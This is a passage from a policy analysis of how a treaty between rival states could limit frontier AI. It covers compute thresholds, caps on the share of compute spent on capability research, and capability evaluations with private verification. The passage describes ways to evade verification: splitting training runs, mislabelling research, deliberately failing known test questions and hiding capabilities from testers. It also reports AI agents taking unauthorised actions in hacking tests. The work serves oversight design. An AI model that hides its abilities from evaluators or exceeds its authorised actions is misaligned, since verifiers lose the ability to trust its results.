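A limit on training compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Much of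 the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few inventions with more and more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the gains would have looked much smaller if compute had not grown. However, the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the figure for 10<sup>23</sup> is a long extrapolation.

Researchers also need compute to try out new ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as depending on compute spending. Recent experience suggests that it depends only partly on compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress but not stop it, especially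 if developers could still improve their data.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy writer Dean Ball points out that companies already try to use less compute because it costs money. A limit gives them another reason. Heim and Koessler reply that gradual gains in efficiency are not deliberate evasion. That is a fair defence of companies, but two states worried about a dangerous model would care little whether anyone had meant to evade the limit.

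### Post-training

After the main training run, called pre-training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, because this later post-training usually took about 1% as much and other companies might repeat it many times on the same model. But they also cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

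The 1% figure is out of date for some leading models. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts the post-training at about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A rule that counted only pre-training would have missed about half the total. Ord adds that this extra training seemed to improve Grok 4 rather little, so an operation of post-training may not improve a model as much as one of pre-training.

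The European Union counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. MIRI's separate cap of 10<sup>23</sup> operations on post-training is stricter, but it would let owners keep models built before the agreement, whatever their size, and continue to train them up to that cap. For a model the size of Grok 4, the cap is 0.02% of the original training compute, but a new technique that needs little compute might still improve the model a good deal.

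### More computing at inference

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best, and neither adds to the training total. Ord cites evidence that using ten times as much computing on a task can be worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, though the benefit levels off after a few such steps. Ord suggests on this basis that a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations might perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>, or 1,000 times as many, if it used 10,000 times as much computing on the task. At the lower rate, that extra computing would be worth only 81 times as much training, so the example is towards the optimistic end.

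Game-playing programs show how much a trained program can gain from doing more computation when it is used. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional, when it chose moves without looking ahead. When the same trained program searched through possible continuations, its rating rose to 5,185, far above the best human players. Go suits this method unusually well because it has clear rules and a clear winner. A computer can also check the results of some parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster, but not whether a research question is promising.

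Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and normally writes a 1,000-token answer, which takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations. With 10,000 times as much computing, one answer would take 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which sixteen H100 chips at 40% utilisation could do in under three minutes. Monitoring in MIRI's proposal begins at sixteen H100s, so a group with slightly fewer could answer some 500 questions a day this way without being monitored. This might be enough for someone who wants help with a few steps in making a weapon. A whole research programme using this much computing per answer would need far more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

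*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a similar argument for controlling training first. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. If inference alone made existing models dangerous, the agreement would have to control much smaller groups of chips.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance using 3% as much training compute. If a treaty counts only the small model's training, it leaves out most of the compute that contributed to that model's performance.

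Distillation can bring a small model close to its teacher's abilities but does not by itself produce abilities the teacher lacks. Under MIRI's draft, companies could still use models built before the agreement as teachers, so new models trained with less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could end up close to the old frontier. MIRI accepts this because it believes the frontier models that existed when it wrote the draft were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The longer governments take to sign, the more capable the available teachers will be, and the less safe that assumption becomes.

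Ord describes how developers might use repeated distillation to train a model that outperforms the original teacher. They would give a model extra compute at inference, train a new model to reproduce the better answers without it, and repeat. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way, but Ord had seen no laboratory do it successfully with language models. Each round would add to the compute used, so a limit on the cumulative total would restrict this method more than it restricts a single round of distillation.

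### Split training and combined systems

Developers could use distributed training to avoid reporting rules. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball imagines a developer who splits a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations among three or four data centres. Each data centre has to report only customers who use enough chips for the whole run, so none would report this developer, even though the total is over the limit. Ball is unsure how many sites a developer could use this way.

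A developer could also split one training run into two declared projects. It could stop just below the limit, call the result a finished model, and then enlarge that model as a new project. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists enlarging a model and reusing parts of existing ones among the known ways to stay under a limit. A treaty can close this gap by adding the operations used to train earlier models to the total for any model built from them. The verifier would then have to trace which models each new one was built from, including any that another company trained.

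Inheritance doesn't settle how to count a system of separate models. For example, a developer could train ten specialist models with 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations each and use an eleventh to send each question to the right specialist. Every model would be legal under MIRI's ban, but training the specialists would take nine times the compute permitted for a single model. The system would probably be weaker than one model trained with all that compute, because the specialists could not share everything they had learned.

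Ordinary software can also make an AI system more capable. Ball mentions AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Researchers raised this to 27 by adding a conventional theorem-proving method, and the improvement would not appear in a count of training operations.

### Lowering the limit over time

If the parties knew the rate of algorithmic progress, they could keep the permitted capability roughly constant by dividing the limit by that rate every year:

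*limit after t years* = *initial limit* ÷ (*yearly gain*)<sup>*t*</sup>

The parties do not know how fast training methods are becoming more efficient. Over three years, they would have to divide the limit by 8 at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and by 125,000 at the high end. Heim and Koessler consider writing rules in terms of effective compute instead, which would follow risk more closely. But the parties would then have to agree on how efficient each other's methods were, which would require revealing them.

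A falling limit also gets harder to verify. If the limit fell threefold a year, MIRI's ban would drop from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations in just over four years, and if it fell tenfold a year, in two. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations but only 18 days for 10<sup>22</sup>, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor groups of chips that small. MIRI set its lower limit at 10<sup>22</sup> partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A ban at that level would start to affect them. Compute also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.5 a year according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), so a million-dollar run would cost about $130,000 after five years. A low limit therefore loses the advantage of sparing small developers.

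Ball describes the reverse problem for domestic regulators. If they raise the limit to keep up with the largest companies, smaller ones soon reach the old level of capability without supervision. If they leave the limit unchanged, it covers more and more of the industry. Wider coverage is part of what the parties to a treaty want, but it requires more inspections.

MIRI starts with a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. It compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. That is a good argument for leaving a wide margin, but the margin runs out over time. Starting at 10<sup>24</sup> instead of 10<sup>26</sup> gains about four years if the margin shrinks threefold a year, and two years if it shrinks tenfold.

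### Restricting research

MIRI's draft treaty would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable or weakens verification, such as work on better methods for distributed training. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thinks governments would need a restriction like this to hold AI back for more than a few months. He considers advances from such research almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method once people know it.

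For training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, MIRI suggests that monitors allow only listed algorithms that existed before the agreement. This would slow the erosion of the compute limit but give up much of its advantage in secrecy, because a person or trusted computer would have to examine the training code to recognise a forbidden algorithm.

Research done away from the large data centres is even harder to check. Barnett proposes tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a state would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers can move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of its secret laboratories too.

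The ban would also have to cover data. If most of the recent gains came from better data, as Ho suspects, a state could keep improving its models while honestly reporting that it had invented no new algorithms. Its companies could buy better examples from experts or filter existing text more carefully. Many ordinary businesses do similar work, so inspectors could not easily tell which work was meant to improve a frontier model.

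Automated research would undermine the restrictions, because interviews with human researchers reveal little if AI systems do the work. The two states could use research controls as a precaution against the development of a model that can automate research, but the controls would be of little use for containing such a model once it existed.

### Using compute only as a filter

Many of the problems shrink if the parties use compute only to choose which models get closer scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler recommend. They could then set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, because crossing it would lead to a test, not a ban. *Beyond Training* takes a similar view, and adds that a limit on training doesn't cover how people use the model afterwards.

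Ord still sees a role for compute limits because the models with the most training can also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably remain above the limit. He suggests a second, lower limit for models trained to reason at length. A regulator might cover every model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations of pre-training, and reasoning models from 10<sup>24</sup>. This would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also give developers a reason to dispute what counts as a reasoning model.

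A compute threshold used to choose which models to test still has to be lowered as training methods improve. If methods become ten times more efficient in a year, a model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the start will need only 10<sup>24</sup> at the end, and a threshold fixed at 10<sup>25</sup> will leave it untested. Lowering the threshold means testing more models, and in a treaty between rivals, both sides would have to trust whoever does the testing.

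## Could an agreement limit the share of computing spent on improving AI?

If an agreement limits only the size of a training run, developers can still use the rest of their computing for experiments, and the better methods they find make the limit less effective. A newer proposal would cap the share of a company's computing used to improve AI, counting training runs and experiments together.

### The demand for pacing

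On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single company could risk slowing down alone.

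Lifland defines pacing as intervening to delay when developers reach a given level of capability. IFP finds the term vague and would tie it to a condition. If automated research crossed an agreed risk threshold, companies would move staff and computing from the riskiest work to serving customers, safety research or society's defences. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

In August the AI Futures Project suggested requiring companies to spend minimum shares of their computing on certain uses, for example 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research share, so a company that used that computing to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project was about safety.

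### From logged jobs to a published figure

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a cap on capability research, enforced through audited disclosures of how companies allocate their compute. A company would first log every job in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. The log would record who started the job, when it ran and on what type of chip. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data used, and any other jobs or AI agents they started. For inference, it would record the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text was later used in training.

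The company would then convert the hours to a single unit, such as hours on an H100. If a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, 96,000 hours on it count as 240,000 H100 hours. This is another counting rule, and a company could game it. A newer chip may be four times as fast as an H100 at one task and twice as fast at another, so a company could run its research on chips that do that work faster than the official ratio implies. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios.

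Next, staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs. Capability research would include experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and any inference that supports this work. A project that makes models both safer and more capable would count as capability research. Idle chips would have their own category.

The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random with odds proportional to the computing they used. If 5% of that computing were mislabelled, a draw of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 79% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description. An outside auditor would check the disclosure, and the company would include it in its financial reports or another filing where false statements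 carry a penalty.

In the worked example, which Larsen and Dean (2026) also give in a blog version of the proposal, most of the computing moves to customers:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total counted as capability** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
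| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

For a company with a million H100s, the number of chips used for capability work would fall from 660,000 to 200,000. The starting figures are plausible. In the example's "before" column, about 80% of computing goes to uses other than serving paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which those uses took at least 73% of compute spending.

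### How much would the cap slow AI?

Cutting research computing by two thirds does not cut progress by two thirds, because researchers can drop their least promising experiments first. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model:

*software progress* ∝ *labour*<sup>0.55</sup> × *research compute*<sup>0.45</sup>

If labour stays the same, cutting the share of computing spent on improving AI from 66% to 20% leaves progress at 58% of its former speed. But AI agents that do research also run on the capped chips. If all the labour came from such agents and shrank in the same proportion, progress would fall to 30% of its former speed. The cap should therefore slow progress more as research becomes more automated, which is when the two states in the running example would need it most.

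Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent disaster and would use it to negotiate something more lasting. A model in Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, allows a rough check. It assumes that total computing doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of research computing. At full speed, 18 months separate an AI that automates software engineering from one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. With a cap of 15% instead of 66%, the time needed, *T* months, follows from:

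2<sup>*T*/12</sup> = 1 + √(66/15) × (2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1) ≈ 4.8

*T* is about 27 months, a delay of nine months. This is close to the estimate of a year but only weakly supports it, because Gan took the scenario's main assumptions from the AI Futures Project.

A fixed share also restricts research less as companies buy more chips. In Gan's scenario, an eighth of the computing does as much after a year as half did at the start. A company under a 20% cap would regain its original amount of research computing in about ten months. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of AI's abilities is proportional to the growth rate of computing. A share cap lowers the amount of research computing once and then lets it grow as fast as before. To keep progress slow, the parties would have to lower the share repeatedly or cap the number of chip-hours.

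The delay reduces danger only if safety researchers learn enough in the meantime. Gan separates the risk of taking each step to a stronger model from the risk that builds up every month a dangerous model exists. Slower development by itself leaves the first risk unchanged and gives the second more months to build up. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### The software overhang

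Lifland wants governments to slow the search for better methods as well as training runs. If they only delay training, researchers will go on finding improvements that nobody can yet use at full scale, a build-up Lifland calls a "software overhang". Once training resumes, developers could apply them all at once, and AI's abilities would jump. Before then, China could steal the unused methods, or they could spread to other developers.

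The jump in capability after a halt in training could be large. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years while methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. The first new run would then achieve as much as a run with nine times the computing would have before the halt. If a cap on research computing held progress to 58% of its usual speed, the factor would be about 3.6 instead of nine. If methods improved tenfold a year, the factor would be 100 without the cap and about 15 with it.

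AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that the jump would happen only if the limit ended suddenly or someone evaded it, and if progress could then largely catch up with where it would have been. Governments could avoid a sudden end by raising the limit in steps. Whether progress could catch up is uncertain, because some methods that work in small experiments fail in large models, and researchers could not find out which until training resumed. Lifland's argument is therefore strongest against a complete halt with a fixed end date, but the worry about theft applies however the limit ends.

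A research cap also creates an overhang of chips, because companies would keep buying them to serve customers and could switch them to research when the cap ended. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool". Lifting a 20% cap could let a company more than triple its research computing within days, so this limit needs to end gradually too.

There is also evidence that software progress needs little computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically.

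That count covers only the experiments in published papers. It leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale, and the number of operations needed for the more demanding improvements was growing about 2.5-fold a year. A large company under a 20% cap would still have far more than eight chips. It could still develop any of Barnett's improvements, but it could test fewer ideas at once. Tadepalli's analysis suggests that this matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra research computing that Anthropic probably added. That supports a cap, though the result comes from modelling rather than an experiment.

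### Research under another name

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry most about outside computing and mislabelled research.

A company's log covers only the computing that the company reports. Its researchers might use someone else's chips, or have another company's AI models do some of the research.

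Work for customers is also hard to inspect, because some customers require the company not to keep their conversations. For those customers, the log has no transcripts for an auditor to read. One of them could be doing AI research and passing the results back to the company.

Capability research is hard to separate from safety research, even when everyone is honest. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, such work would count as capability research, which makes relabelling harder but forces some safety projects to compete for the 20% capability allowance. They admit that they have no crisp definition, but think this is tolerable as long as nobody can use the exempt computing to make models much more capable. That condition is demanding, because exempt research in their example gets 11% of all computing,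 more than half as much as capability research. A company could exceed the cap without lying by deciding every doubtful case in its own favour.

Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat, but they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. If the 6% refers to all of a company's computing, a company that reported using 20% for research could really be using 26%. By Tadepalli's formula, its software would then improve about 13% faster than the cap allowed, if labour stayed the same. If the 6% refers only to the reported research, the true figure would be about 21%, and the difference would hardly matter.

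Even the larger error is tolerable in a scheme meant to slow research, but it would be far too large for a ban on dangerous training runs. Six per cent of a million H100s is 60,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a run at MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under 12 hours, or repeat Grok 4's training in eight months.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but calls them "fairly easy to game". Leicht would add safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) support the cap but would ideally combine it with a waiting period before companies use new models for research. They judge the cap about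 as good as the waiting period, or slightly better.

### Between rival states

Within one country, the scheme can rely on the law. An executive who signs a false disclosure risks prosecution, and IFP thinks a government might be able to enforce domestic rules today without new technology. A government that sends a false declaration to a rival doesn't face that risk, and it may have ordered the cheating itself, so IFP expects agreements between states to need stronger verification.

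They would also need more disclosure than a limit on training runs, because sorting research into categories requires knowing what it is about. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing and check whether those are capability research. This would spare most projects from inspection, but the largest jobs are likely to include the ones a state most wants to hide. The August proposal's rule that companies publish their safety research would make some of this inspection unnecessary, but a government would hardly publish work on the weaknesses of its military systems. A state could also pass off a secret laboratory as a military customer.

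The two states would also have to agree on whose computing the percentage applies to. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI computing at about nine to one. As a simplified example, give China a million H100s and the United States nine million:

| Rule | Chinese research | American research |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of each country's computing | 200,000 chips | 1,800,000 chips |
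| The same number of chips for each | 200,000 chips | 200,000 chips, or 2.2% of its total |

China has an obvious reason to reject limiting both countries to the same percentage of their computing, since the United States would still have more for AI research. The United States has an obvious reason to reject limiting both to the same amount, which would remove that advantage. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing of a Chinese counterpart does research only about 1.9 times as fast. Parrack argues that the United States can accept a slower pace because of its advantage in computing.

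The margin of error is just as unequal. If auditors could miss 6% of each country's computing, they could miss 540,000 American chips, more than twice as many as China could legally use for research.

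## Can the results of capability evaluations serve as a treaty limit?

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or making training code run faster, and count how many it completes. The output clause proposed for the two rival states would forbid them from keeping or using a model that, without human help, scores above Y on an agreed set of AI research tasks.

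A treaty limit based on evaluation results is attractive because it would not weaken as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart call evaluations a more direct measure of progress in AI than compute thresholds. If better data or distillation makes a small model good at research, its score rises, and the limit applies however little computing power the developer used. The parties would not have to agree on the rate of algorithmic progress or on how to count synthetic data.

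### Testing before the model is finished

Capability tests can only be run on a model that already exists, so a dangerous model may have been built before anyone tests it. The tests can also go wrong. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writes that in August Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled hacking tests. The actions caused no known harm.

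The parties could test earlier, on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even during a run. Two rival states could agree on shorter intervals. If a run lasts 100 days at a steady pace, only a tenth of the computing remains after a test on day 90.

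Unfinished models are harder to test, however. A checkpoint from pre-training cannot yet follow instructions or use tools reliably, so testers would have to give it some post-training first, and if they rushed this, the results would understate what the finished model could do. Large improvements can also come late, so a low score for one version is weak evidence about the next. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks.

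Forecasts based on smaller models would give earlier warning. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, released in 2023, it used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But the company also reported a test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Long tasks are especially hard to forecast because small gains in reliability multiply. If a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right, its chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of 20:

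| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |

Forecasters who measure single steps will predict the jump more easily than those who count finished tasks. But this formula ignores that models can notice and correct their mistakes. A forecast might justify an early inspection or a pause in training, but it would be weak proof of a violation, because the accused state could answer that the forbidden model did not exist yet.

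### How far a score can move

Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurements. A capability test score depends on the model and on how hard testers worked to draw out its full ability, an effort researchers call elicitation.

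Much of that work goes into the scaffold, the software that divides a task into steps and connects the model to its tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web research and file reading. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, and GPT-5.5's by 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. One scaffold also came with different tools, so the gap does not measure the effect of scaffolding alone.

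The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend on it less. Starace cites an earlier comparison that found a similar gap on programming tasks, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

Models also score higher when testers let them use more computing. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let each model read and write far more text than usual, measured in tokens, and submit answers repeatedly:

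| Test | Usual allowance | Larger allowance | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

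The gain was large on some tests and negligible on others, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. In separate hacking tests, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally made better use of large token allowances. If a treaty fixed the allowance, the test could underestimate each new generation of models by more than the previous one.

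Minor settings matter too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites evidence that changing the randomness or maximum length of the answers can reorder the leading models.

Leaked questions, by contrast, inflate scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new problems to match a public test of school-level arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had learned from the old ones in training, though the leading models did about equally well on both. Under a treaty, an inflated score would make a model look more dangerous than it was. The greater worry is that a state that knew the questions could make sure its model failed them. Verifiers would therefore need to keep producing new, secret questions.

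Even secret tests stop measuring models accurately once the models improve enough. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a human professional would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR uses 228 tasks and GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule for fitting trends and omits models with a horizon above 16 hours, because the set has too few longer tasks to place them accurately. Models went from the bottom of this scale to beyond its reliable range in about three and a half years.

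A treaty meant to last ten years would need to replace its test several times, and each time the parties would have to agree on what score matched the old limit. Without a common scale, each government would have a reason to write easy questions that pushed its rival's model over the limit. Measuring tasks by how long they take human experts could help, because a limit of, say, eight hours would keep its meaning when the tasks changed. Experts from both states could time themselves on each new task.

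### What a low score proves

A model that completes a fresh task unaided has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, or may have run out of tokens or failed by chance. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times on every task under each set of conditions. A model that can solve a problem one time in ten will fail all five attempts 59% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Even after 100 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3%.

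A success rate of 3% can be enough for the model's owner. If a computer can check the results, the owner can run the model a thousand times and keep the successes.

Repeating the test doesn't help if the testers have missed a better way of using the model. If someone finds one later, a model that passed in January could break the limit in June with the same weights. Scher and Thiergart say a verifier would want proof of sufficient elicitation, but they think this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI. The two states could therefore treat a high score as firm evidence and a low one as provisional, to be checked again when elicitation improves.

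### Setting a limit with an error range

Suppose the two states set Y at 50% of the research tasks. If a model completes a share *s* of *n* tasks, chance alone gives a 95% range of about:

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a model completes 45 of 100 tasks, its score has an uncertainty range of roughly 35% to 55%, so the verifier cannot tell whether the model is above or below a 50% limit. The treaty has to specify whether the verifier or the prover bears the burden of proof. If the verifier must show that the whole range is above 50%, it cannot object until a model scores 60%. If the prover must show that the whole range is below 50%, the highest score that passes is 40%.

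The verifier also has to allow for ability the test failed to draw out. The next table uses two figures from the experiments above: 12 points, roughly the average gain from a larger allowance on FrontierMath, and 28 points, Starace's largest gap between scaffolds.

| What the prover has to allow for | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Chance, with 100 tasks | 40% |
| Chance and 12 points of missed ability | 29% |
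| Chance and 28 points of missed ability | 15% |

With 400 tasks, the figure in the second row rises to 45%. Adding tasks does not reduce the ability that the tests miss, just as taking more measurements could not remove the bias in estimates of the size of Soviet nuclear tests. Seismologists could check their estimates against explosions of known size. Testers can practise on models whose abilities they know, but they have no comparable check for a model stronger than any before it.

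The rule in the last row would ban many models that are well below the intended limit. But it would also give developers a reason to help with elicitation, because a state that could show testers had missed little would get a smaller allowance for missed capabilities.

The parties could avoid disputes over how much ability a test missed by defining the score through a procedure with a fixed scaffold, token allowance and number of attempts, similar to the counting rules for missile warheads. Two laboratories that followed the procedure should get nearly the same result. But fixing the procedure would also make the limit a poorer guide to the danger, because the owner could run the model with a better scaffold the next day.

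### Testing the right model in private

A verifier needs to confirm that the agreed test ran on the model the other state actually uses, without either side revealing its model weights or test questions.

Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, so the fingerprints of the tested and released weights may differ even when the developer is honest. They suggest keeping a secure record of every change, which could show that the released model is only a slightly altered version of the tested one. A small change can still add an important ability, so the parties would have to decide how much change requires a new test.

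Confidential computing hides a model's weights and the test questions in a sealed part of a computer, called an enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's servers (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The enclave releases only the overall result and a signed record of the test. Anyone can compare that record with the model that later answers users.

The prototype tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from running the model on general-purpose processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while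 the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the AI chip. Some of that difference came from other settings, but a private test that lowers scores would help a violator appear to comply with a treaty limit.

FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current confidential computing as generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It also warns of limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Because both sides would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to believe. But breaking a single enclave would then be enough to leak the secrets.

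A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the model with those weights produced it from the question asked. Checking the proof is quick, but generating it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, in a form of exact arithmetic that AI chips are not designed for. One system they review needed almost 15 minutes for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

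The cost of these proofs is falling quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that 4,096 tokens came from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about 6 cents. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a 400-billion-parameter model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times that of normal processing.

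A government probably has enough computing power for this. A test with 100 tasks, five attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt would use 5 billion tokens. Solberg gives FlashProve's speed as about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip. At that rate, one chip would take 17 months and a thousand chips would take about half a day. The estimate is optimistic because FlashProve reached that speed on passages of 1,024 tokens, and an agent working on a long task handles much longer ones.

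Such proofs cover a copy of the model rewritten in whole numbers, which behaves slightly differently from the original. For one model, Solberg's copy chose the same next token 86.3% of the time. For two others, the copies scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests, a small error compared with those from elicitation. A more serious problem is that the proof protects the weights but not the test. The developer's own computers must read the questions to answer them, so the verifier could safely use each question only once.

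Song instead proposes proving random samples of the original model's computation. By default, the method accepts an answer even if just under half of the computation behind it was wrong. That may be strict enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it is too loose to catch a state that wants to hide a capability. Stricter settings take longer.

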